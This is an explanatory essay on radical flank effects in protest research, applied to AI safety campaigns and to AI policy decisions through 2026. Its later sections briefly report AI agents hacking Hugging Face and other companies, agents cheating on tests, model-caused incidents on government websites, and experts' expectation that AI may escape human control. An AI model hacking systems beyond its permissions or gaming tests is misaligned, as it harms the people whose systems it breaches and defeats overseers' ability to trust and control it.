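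In the climate experiment, participants first read about a group that wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. The group either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged energy companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Participants then read about a second group, Global Warming Warning, which lobbied, organised petitions and held peaceful demonstrations. They rated their support for this second group out of 100.

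Those who had read about radical tactics gave Global Warming Warning an average of 73.15, and the others gave it 69.31. Individual ratings varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of about 27.8 points. Dividing the difference by this spread gives a standard measure of effect size,

$$d = \frac{73.15-69.31}{27.8}\approx 0.14.$$

This is a small effect. If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics made no difference. The standard error of the difference is

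$$27.8\times\sqrt{\frac{4}{1656}}\approx 1.37$$

points, so the true gain probably lies between 1.2 and 6.5 points. In the animal rights experiment support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, which is also an effect of about 0.14.

Radical demands barely affected support for the moderates. Support for Global Warming Warning rose by about half a point, which could easily be due to chance. But the demands hurt the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, demanding an end to all use of animal products cut that group's support by 1.93 points out of seven, twice the 0.95 points it lost through radical tactics. A group with extreme demands and peaceful methods would therefore lose considerable support without helping moderate groups much. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public judges a group more by its actions than by its mission statement.

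Participants who had read about radical tactics saw the second group as less radical and identified with it more, which fits the contrast explanation. But they read the two descriptions one after the other, which makes contrast especially likely. Someone who sees a blockade on the news and a petition three months later may not compare them.

The experiments also don't quite measure the effect defined above, because they compare a radical first group with a peaceful first group rather than with no first group. If reading about one peaceful group made the next seem less special, moderates would look better after a radical group than after a peaceful one, even if the radicals hadn't helped them.

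### Does the result hold up?

Dasch and colleagues tested the same idea before Simpson's results came out. In their first study, 485 people in Britain read one of three versions of a fictitious newspaper article about a university that had cut back on sustainable catering. In one version, two groups called PlanetVeg and SuperGreens both protested peacefully. In another, PlanetVeg stayed peaceful, but SuperGreens harassed people who wouldn't sign its petition and held a demonstration that injured a security guard. In the third, both groups were violent. Support for PlanetVeg averaged 3.36 out of seven when both groups were peaceful and 4.12 when only SuperGreens was violent, an effect size of 0.50.

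Their other study, of 455 Americans, was about a campaign against fracking. The peaceful group's gain was much smaller (0.16) and not statistically significant, although people who already sympathised with the environmental cause did support it more. The violent group lost support compared with an article in which everyone was violent. Dasch and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may have differed because the American article said the groups had once been a single movement that split over tactics, while the British article mentioned no such history.

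*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the catering study with 127 Americans and found almost no effect (0.03). The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Kane would have needed about 1,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14.

| Experiment | People compared | Moderates' gain, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.26 |
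| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.23 |
| Dasch and colleagues, catering | 319 | 0.50 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 305 | 0.16 | −0.06 to 0.38 |
| Kane, catering | 127 | 0.03 | −0.32 to 0.38 |

Weighted by their precision, these results average about 0.17. That is probably too high, because it leaves out two other large experiments that found no gain but didn't report a figure that could be averaged.

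*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, the larger study, tested a representative sample of 8,001 French people. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. The extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. If the researchers divided people evenly among the five conditions, each had about 1,600, enough to detect an effect of 0.14 nearly every time. This is the best evidence against a general radical flank effect, and its control group also brings it closer to the definition.

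For *Worth the Risk?* (2025), Joly, Wagner and Carstens gave about 1,700 people in Germany a report of a climate protest in Berlin that either took place in a park or blocked the street beside it. Blocking the street made no difference to people's feelings about Fridays for Future or to their voting intentions. With about 570 people in each of three groups, the study could easily have missed an effect of 0.14. Many participants also already had firm ideas about climate activists. Of those who read about the protest in the park, 23% later said that the activists had blocked the street.

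The moderates' own behaviour may explain some of the disagreement. In *They're going too far*, a representative sample of 1,407 Austrians supported a moderate climate group more when a radical group was present, but only if the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals instead of endorsing them. Distancing made the moderates seem less radical, and people identified with them more. In Simpson's experiments, the moderate group gained support without commenting on the radicals, so publicly denouncing them may not always be necessary. But Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents can cancel the benefit by convincing people that the two groups are the same.

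A systematic review by Chamberlain and Madsen (2025), as summarised by the University of Hamburg, found that radicals usually either help or harm moderates, and that harm is more likely when the radicals are violent. Simpson's experiments found a benefit to moderates from radicals who threw stones at cars or, in some cases, advocated violence against farmers, so Waging Nonviolence is wrong to say that researchers have found this benefit only for nonviolent radicals. PlanetVeg gained support even though the SuperGreens injured someone. However, readers may forgive a movement more easily for an injury in a made-up article than for a real one.

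### Just Stop Oil and the M25

The best-known test outside the laboratory studied a Just Stop Oil campaign. From 7 to 11 November 2022, the group's activists climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. Social Change Lab, a research organisation that studies protest, knew the dates in advance. It commissioned a nationally representative survey just before the campaign and questioned 1,415 of the respondents again afterwards. Ostarek and colleagues later published the study in Nature Sustainability.

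Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The United Nations climate conference COP27 began the day before the blockade and lasted until 18 November, so the rise alone is weak evidence that the blockade increased support. But people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, by 0.09 points for each extra point of awareness.

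The researchers' own figures suggest that the blockade accounts for only part of the rise. Average awareness went up from 2.71 to 2.92, so it would predict a rise in support of

$$0.09\times(2.92-2.71)\approx 0.02$$

points. The actual rise was 0.06 points, from 4.35 to 4.41. On this estimate about a third of the improvement came from growing awareness of Just Stop Oil, and the rest from something else, such as COP27. The blockade could have had further effects on people who already knew the group well, which the calculation would miss.

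Even that third is open to doubt, because people who followed the news closely that week would have heard more about the climate in general as well as about Just Stop Oil. Social Change Lab replies that general climate news should also have raised their support for climate policies, whereas greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was linked, if anything, to slightly lower support, and that link was not statistically significant. This is a good answer, but randomisation would have been more convincing. The survey also asked about the two groups together, which could itself have made Friends of the Earth look milder.

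### The cost to the activists and to the cause

Radical groups that help moderate ones usually reduce their own support. PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020) covers *The Activist's Dilemma*, by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, apparently an earlier version, describes experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property reduced support because people identified less with the movement. Feinberg and Willer also worked on the experiments in which radicals helped moderates. The findings are compatible because one is about support for the group using extreme tactics and the other is about support for more moderate groups.

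Almost every study finds that radical protests reduce support for the activists themselves. In Germany, support for the protesters' actions fell from 8.0 to 5.9 on an 11-point scale when they blocked the street. Results differ on whether support for the cause falls too. Support for the German protesters' demands didn't change, and neither did support for climate policies in Simpson's experiment. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports similar results from 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, who thought less of activists who blockaded and spray-painted property but no less of the wider climate movement. In the much larger French experiment, however, extreme protests lowered both people's willingness to join the climate movement and their support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with bigger drops after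 more extreme protests.

Asking people how protests affect them is a poor substitute for an experiment. The University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests* found that 46% of respondents thought disruptive protests reduced their support for efforts to address climate change, while 13% thought the protests increased it. But reminding people of such protests did not change their beliefs about climate change. Believing in climate change isn't the same as supporting action on it, but many of the 46% may have been expressing annoyance with the protesters rather than a real drop in support.

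Defenders of disruptive protest object that participants in most of these experiments read one short text about a protest and answer questions minutes later. Real campaigns last for months, and their effects may build up or wear off. Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) makes this argument and says that most evidence of a backlash comes from such experiments. The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the criticism is fair. Commons Library's *Disruptive protest tactics* reports, for example, that public attitudes towards animals got worse after protesters disrupted the Grand National horse race, then improved within six months.

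Support for a movement can also fall over time. Clean Energy Wire's *Support for climate movement halves as Germans reject street blockades* reports that support for the climate movement in Germany fell from 68% in 2021 to 34% in May 2023. Radical protests may have hurt the reputation of the whole movement, and more than reading a single article could, but the drop could also have other causes, since energy prices soared in between. Dasch and colleagues cite further evidence of harm outside the laboratory, including a study in which the Green Party won fewer votes near places where activists had committed sabotage.

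Most research on officials examines protest in general rather than how radicals affect moderates. In one experiment that Climate Emergency Fund cites, Belgian politicians saw made-up news stories about demonstrations and moved towards the protesters' position, particularly when the protest was large and its message united. This suggests that marches are more persuasive than blockades by a dozen people. The fund also cites a study of the Vietnam War in which disruptive protests made Congress more likely to vote for peace but seemed to slow the pace of voting. Neither study shows whether officials became more willing to work with moderate groups.

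### From motorways to AI companies

All of these studies are about other causes, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. The biggest difference from the Just Stop Oil case is that the AI groups are much less well known. Even before the M25 campaign, 87% of the people in Social Change Lab's survey had heard of Just Stop Oil. PauseAI's largest rally drew about 1,000 people, and Stop AI is much smaller. Suppose one adult in ten has heard of Stop AI, and that its blockades raise those people's support for a moderate group by 0.14 standard deviations. The average for the whole population would then rise by only 0.014 standard deviations, and researchers would need two surveys of about 80,000 people each to detect it reliably. Friends of the Earth has been well known for decades, but moderate AI groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI are obscure, and voters can't start to prefer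 a group they have never heard of.

The obscurity of AI protest groups makes the experiments more relevant in one respect. Participants knew only what they had just read about PlanetVeg or Global Warming Warning, and many people who see a news story about an AI protest know just as little about the group behind it. For the comparison to hold, however, the story would also have to describe a moderate group, and a report of arrests at OpenAI often won't. The comparison fits officials and technology workers less well, because they are far more likely to know the groups already. A small protest could change their opinions a good deal, in either direction.

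The experiments suggest that PauseAI and Stop AI should affect moderates differently. PauseAI combines a radical demand with lawful protest, and in Simpson's results that combination reduced support for the group without helping moderates. Stop AI's blockades might make other groups look moderate by contrast, and PauseAI could even be the main beneficiary. Hunger strikes may work differently from blockades. Joly and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought better of rebel groups after reading that they used hunger strikes, while blockades and sit-ins had no significant effect.

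Any benefit depends on people telling the groups apart, and Social Change Lab thinks the effect may work best in large movements with clearly separate wings. PauseAI US says it has never worked with Stop AI, and this kind of distancing helped moderates in the Austrian experiment. But PauseAI also says Stop AI's founders split from it because they wanted to break the law, which resembles the history in Dasch's fracking article, where the moderates gained little. Extinction Rebellion has now become involved too, and because it is much better known than any AI protest group, people may judge the whole cause by what they already think of its climate blockades.

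Simpson and colleagues found the same flank effect among Republicans, Democrats and independents, even though climate change already divides the parties, which suggests that party politics matters less than one might expect. However, Social Change Lab found a weak tendency towards polarisation in Britain, where people who didn't identify with Friends of the Earth became slightly less supportive of climate policies as they learned more about Just Stop Oil. AI safety isn't yet associated with one American party as climate policy is, but protesters could lead voters to see it that way. Moderates who need votes from both parties would then lose more than a small gain in popularity could offset.

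The comparison with climate protest is least reliable for moderates who work at AI companies. Many AI safety researchers work for the firms whose entrances Stop AI wants to block, whereas Friends of the Earth is not part of an oil company. The public may therefore see these researchers as part of the target rather than as the reasonable wing of a movement. Protests might strengthen the researchers' position inside the company if executives decide they would rather listen to the safety team than have crowds outside. But threats against staff could just as easily make colleagues suspicious of anyone who sounds like the protesters.

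An experiment on the public's reaction would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give one group an article about a blockade of an AI company, a second an article about a lawful march, and a third an article unrelated to AI. They could then ask everyone about a moderate AI safety organisation and a specific policy, such as compulsory testing by outsiders. Comparing the first group with the third would measure the radical flank effect as defined above, and about 2,400 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.14. With a larger sample, they could also vary whether the moderates condemn the blockade and whether they work for the company.

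## What the policy record shows

The experiments on radical flanks measure what the public thinks of moderate groups. Laws depend on far fewer people, such as governors and senators, and researchers cannot randomly assign them to read about a blockade. The remaining evidence is the record of what governments have decided about AI since 2023, and the letters, bills and donations that came before those decisions.

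To judge influence, it helps to ask who wanted a decision, who could get a meeting with the people making it, how closely the result matched the request, and what else could have produced it. Claims of influence usually run into trouble over the rival explanations. Suppose a campaign is equally likely to be effective or useless. If it is effective, the government adopts the policy 80% of the time. If it is useless, other pressures still lead the government to adopt the policy 60% of the time. Once the policy passes, the probability that the campaign was effective is

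$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.6}\approx 0.57,$$

hardly more than before. If other pressures would have produced the policy only 10% of the time, the same victory would raise the probability to 89%. An unusual detail that only one group was asking for is therefore much better evidence than a law on something everyone was already worried about.

### When governments listen to experts

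Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, asked when people who work on AI can persuade governments. He treated them as an epistemic community and took five conditions for success from earlier research by the political scientist Mai'a Cross:

- The issue is uncertain and politically prominent.
- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
- The subject is technical, respected data exist, and the experts' goals fit the norms of the institutions they want to change.
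- The experts get involved early, or while officials are still settling technical questions.
- The experts are credible, and more united and certain than their opponents.

Belfield, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote about AI researchers and campaigners in general, so most of his examples have little to do with extinction. Campaigners against autonomous weapons got the subject onto the United Nations' agenda but did not get a ban. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the American military, and Google decided not to renew it. Belfield attributes results like this partly to the bargaining power of skilled staff, whom AI companies depend on and can't easily replace.

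He thought the conditions largely held in 2020. But he expected positions to harden and the subject to get caught up in wider politics, which would leave experts less room to influence governments.

### From open letters to Bletchley

In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked labs for a six-month pause and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. No leading lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk signed the letter and started a new AI company the same year.

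On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a milder statement, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Eight days later Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety. At Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of possible catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced models, and Biden's executive order required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful ones.

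The statement had less influence than its timing suggests. In April, Sunak's government had promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, and he had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei six days before the statement came out. ChatGPT had already made the subject urgent, and Sunak wanted Britain to matter in a new industry. He might well have held a summit without the statement.

There is better evidence that the community influenced what the institutes did. Sunak's government chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently published an article warning about a race to "God-like AI", to run the taskforce that became the British institute. Paul Christiano advised the taskforce and later led safety work at the American institute. A government that only wanted to appear active had no need to pick these people. METR's founders were already doing what became the institutes' main task, testing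 models for dangerous abilities.

The radical demand in 2023, a pause in AI development, may have made testing look like a reasonable compromise. Haines thought something similar had happened with civil rights, when Congress picked the milder of two sets of demands. But officials could also have preferred testing because it cost less and offended nobody. The first PauseAI UK protest had two participants, so radical tactics can't have had much influence.

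Some of these gains did not last. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and AGORA, a database of AI policy, now marks it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Both institutes survived, but their governments removed the word "safety" from their names. In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI lists companies' work with the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, among the existing building blocks.

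### California's two bills

The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several members of Congress opposed the bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

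Newsom objected that the bill covered large models in harmless uses but not small ones in dangerous uses. He asked a group of academics for advice, and their report recommended more transparency. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto. It requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It leaves out the vetoed bill's compulsory audits and shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it.

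This is the clearest case of moderate influence. Industry lobbying is a good explanation for what Wiener left out of the law, but it doesn't explain well why he kept the requirement that companies publish plans for catastrophes. Few voters were asking for that requirement, so the law would probably not have taken this form without the people who had spent years asking for it.

SB 1047 may also have acted as a radical flank by making SB 53 look modest. But Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and legislators often get a second bill through by removing whatever sank the first. It is hard to tell whether Wiener's second bill succeeded because of such changes or because it looked modest beside the first. Radical tactics had no visible role. Guido Reichstadter was on the 29th day of his hunger strike outside Anthropic when Newsom signed SB 53, but nothing suggests that the governor had the strike in mind.

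### The Senate keeps state laws alive

The community had to find new arguments once Trump returned to power. The Future of Life Institute (2025) told his administration in March that compulsory off-switches would protect the presidency from loss of control. It also asked for AI free of "ideological agendas" and a ban on models with superhuman persuasion. This was a sensible attempt to fit the administration's norms. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, opposed ideological bias, which officials already wanted to do, and called for research on controlling AI. It did not require off-switches or ban persuasive models.

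Meanwhile, Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws, which would have blocked SB 53. The House put a ten-year ban into its budget bill in May 2025. Amodei argued that AI was moving too fast for a ten-year freeze and asked for a national transparency standard, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Several AI safety groups also lobbied against the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

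The community opposed the ban, but so did many others with more voters behind them. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child safety groups and musicians all objected to it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had negotiated a five-year compromise, abandoned it because she thought it would leave children and artists unprotected. The 99–1 vote also overstates the opposition, since senators who had favoured the ban had little reason to vote for it once they knew it would fail. The ban would probably have failed even without opposition from Amodei and the safety groups. No radical group had a visible part in the vote.

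The idea soon returned in the White House's proposed framework, which would override state laws without creating any new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a federal bill that would similarly override state laws while regulating the most advanced AI. The legal institute LawAI reports that Lori Trahan agreed partly because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April 2026. Politicians don't always give their real reasons, but Trahan had little to gain by crediting an AI company's product.

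### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Reports differ on how many people signed because the list kept growing. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy saved that evening by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has the same total, with 867 named signatures and 267 anonymous ones. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* gives more than 1,290, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives 1,324 on 2 August.

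Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a first-day breakdown based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These small minorities included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, makes clear that the signatories wanted the government to make a pause possible but were not asking for one.

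The letter came in the middle of a busy year, and the order of events matters for deciding what it achieved.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos |
| 2 June | Trump signs an order for voluntary government review of new models |
| 10 June | Amodei asks for compulsory testing |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its agents hacked Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Employees publish their letter |
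| 3–4 August | The White House reviews its testing framework with four companies |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| 30 November | Amodei and OpenAI's leaders publish separate proposals |

Officials were already acting before the employees wrote to them. The White House meeting in August looks like a quick response to the letter, but Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, traces the framework to the June order. Trump had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier draft of that order and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, Fortune (2026) reports. The Future of Life Institute attributed the White House's change of direction to Mythos, which it called a wake-up call (Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*). The employees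 knew about the government's existing work and presented their request as building on it, as Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* shows.

Their main request went largely unmet. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety around the time of the September accord, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although his administration had agreed to a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The letter had more visible influence on state politicians. On 3 September the sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI urged the labs to agree on a way of pacing development. Their statement, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), begins with AI agents that had cheated on tests and hacked companies. Those incidents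 probably alarmed the politicians, and the letter may have led them to ask for pacing in particular. But they already supported regulation, so they were easy to persuade.

Belfield's account of Project Maven suggests why the employees' letter achieved less. Google's employees could harm the company, but AI researchers have no similar leverage over the president. The industry was also divided. Four days before the letter, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, had defended openly available models in their own letter, which OpenAI later joined. The Decoder notes that even the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* disagreed with each other.

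### What Amodei asked for and what he got

In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs had to improve their models more slowly because work on preventing harm could not keep up. He wanted outside evaluators with the same access as employees, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and talks with China that left export controls in place.

Seventeen days later Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Amodei called it a start. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’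 executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

Amodei wanted outside evaluators and limits on the pace of AI development. The accord included only the evaluators, on a voluntary basis. He probably deserves some credit for that, because he had asked for something similar shortly before. But a long run of security failures had made outside checks an obvious response, and companies could accept them more easily than limits on pace.

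On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for a law that would require companies to assess risks, let outsiders test their models and accept evaluators inside their offices, and would limit how quickly AI could improve itself. He also wants the government to be able to block training or a release. The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that no new laws and no real enforcement had followed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

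In the Austrian experiment, moderates gained support when they distanced themselves from radicals. Amodei distanced himself from protesters by rejecting a pause as both infeasible and undesirable, but this did not earn him much goodwill in Washington, perhaps because officials were comparing him with other chief executives, who held less radical views than he did.

*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that some Republican and Democratic lawmakers complained that AI leaders kept switching between promises of prosperity and warnings of doom. Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei objecting to his "panic-inducing commentary". Officials were also angry that Amodei had attended the September gathering without mentioning that Anthropic's models had caused incidents affecting government websites. Anthropic told them about the incidents on 8 October, and says it did so once it had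 finished its reviews.

That month Anthropic circulated a safety bill that would have overridden state laws, a step the company had usually opposed, and then retreated from parts of it. The draft also caused an outcry by defining a catastrophe as 50 or more deaths. SB 53 uses almost the same number, but its definition had drawn little objection when Newsom signed it a year earlier. Belfield had warned that the subject would become more political, and the different reactions to such similar technical definitions are a good sign that it has.

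Most of this is evidence that moderates damaged their own case. The lawmakers were complaining about people who sell AI while warning about it, not about people who had blocked doors. Protesters outside Anthropic are unlikely to have given Amodei the idea of a speed limit on self-improving AI. They demanded a ban eleven days before he proposed the limit, but he had raised the danger months earlier.

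The evidence that campaigners influenced policy is slightly stronger in Britain. VandeHei and Allen report that Hassabis endorsed a call by the prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. PauseAI had held its largest rally nine days before the endorsement, and ControlAI had been lobbying British politicians for much longer. Either could have influenced Burnham, but so could the hacking incidents, and nothing shows that the rally changed his mind.

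### The charge of regulatory capture

Trump's adviser David Sacks said in September that fears about AI were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. His charge of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, rests on the argument that fixed costs burden small companies more than large ones. If following the rules costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion and 20% for a start-up with $100 million.

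A law that applies only to the biggest developers would avoid this problem, so the threshold matters a lot. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October draft covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Sacks said this would eventually include most of Silicon Valley. He had a point, because if the price of computing halves every two years, a model that costs $40 million to train today will cost $10 million in four years, and a fixed threshold will cover smaller and smaller companies. But Congress could solve this by raising the threshold as models grow, so it's an objection to the draft rather than to regulation.

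Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather let people sue companies whose products harm them. This would work quite well for ordinary harm, but it works badly for catastrophes because a company can't pay out more than it owns. A firm worth $1 trillion has no more financial reason to avoid $100 trillion of damage than to avoid $1 trillion.

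Some critics outside the right are also suspicious of Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and doubts that the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation, but wouldn't let Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

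Anthropic's behaviour supports both readings. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and it now waits 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one. Both choices slow its own development. But Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the news. Investors apparently didn't expect the plan to hurt the company. A rule can be good for Anthropic and still be needed. The charge matters here mainly because politicians can use it to dismiss the proposals without arguing about the risk.

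### Incidents, public opinion and lobbying

The Hugging Face break-in seems to best explain the events of late summer. Altman said he had felt it "viscerally", and later that labs might have to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan also connects the break-in with the employees' letter, which came a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident. But earlier warnings had prepared people to see the break-in as a sign of danger. In June, Anthropic had published its case for being able to pace automated research, and Amodei was already calling for mandatory tests for loss of control (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). The community seems to have had more influence on what people proposed than on when they acted, which depended on incidents.

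The break-in can't explain anything before July 2026, including the Bletchley summit, SB 53 and Trump's June order. Mythos is a more complicated rival explanation for the June order, because Anthropic both built the model and warned officials about it. A company that cared less about safety might have released it without drawing attention to the danger.

Laws on AI are much weaker than public opinion would suggest. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities in both parties, while only 8% said it was developing too slowly. Congress had still passed nothing. Voters may hold this opinion without caring enough to change their vote, and those who say "too fast" may be worried about jobs or data centres rather than extinction. Public opinion does help explain why politicians avoided siding openly with the industry.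 The community's warnings may have contributed to that opinion, in which case public opinion and the community's influence aren't completely separate explanations.

Industry lobbying is the best explanation for what governments didn't adopt. It helped to defeat SB 1047 and has shaped federal proposals since. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal covered overriding state laws in far more detail than how to measure risk or who would assess it. Companies had thus become both sponsors of safety legislation and a major limit on its contents. Many of them also employ members of the community's moderate wing, which makes it hard to distinguish the community from the industry lobby.

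### What national security officials think

Some officials are more worried than their governments' policies suggest. For *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed current and former American national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. Of those surveyed, 72% ranked hostile use of AI, such as to build biological or cyber weapons, among the three greatest AI threats to national security. A third expected AI to permanently escape human control within ten years. Four in ten saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million or more people by 2050.

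Survey respondents also stated the largest risk of catastrophe they would accept for American leadership in AI, and 61% thought the actual risk was at least that large. Since only 40% put the risk at 5% or more, at least 21% must have set their limit below 5%, assuming they had the same kind of catastrophe in mind in both answers. Of the 42 respondents who answered the cybersecurity section, 93% wanted compulsory rules to reduce AI's risks in that area.

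The Future of Life Institute helped pay for the survey, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer its 70 questions. But the summer's hacking incidents can't have inflated the results, because the survey closed before they happened. The institute observes that respondents who support compulsory regulation anonymously have mostly not called for it in public. If that is typical, more expert briefings might achieve little, and PauseAI's argument that sympathetic officials need visible support from voters becomes more plausible. However, the survey doesn't show that protests would provide that support.

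### Money in the midterms

Both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), industry-backed super PACs wanted to block state AI rules and punish the politicians behind them. Public First, which supports AI regulation, spent on the other side, and its network received $20 million from Anthropic.

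The Intercept's analysis of campaign finance records, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it (42%) supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety bill in New York's state assembly and lost his race for Congress in June. Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI, though a losing candidate has reason to find something good in the result. His defeat doesn't seem to have frightened other state politicians much, since the sponsors of the state laws issued their joint statement less than three months later.

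Leading the Future was more careful after that. It had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October and still had $34 million. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes their change of tactics to a backlash in both parties.

Most Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, including the super PACs' biggest general election bet, in South Carolina (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called this a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. The losses are weak evidence that voters were punishing the industry, because Republicans did badly overall, and Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, as Parekh notes. A fair test would compare these Republicans with others in equally competitive seats who took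 no AI money. Whether the new Congress treats AI differently also matters, because the spending is meant to influence votes in Congress.

Radical groups had no visible part in any of this. The two networks together spent more than 35 times as much on Bores's race alone as PauseAI had spent in its first three years.

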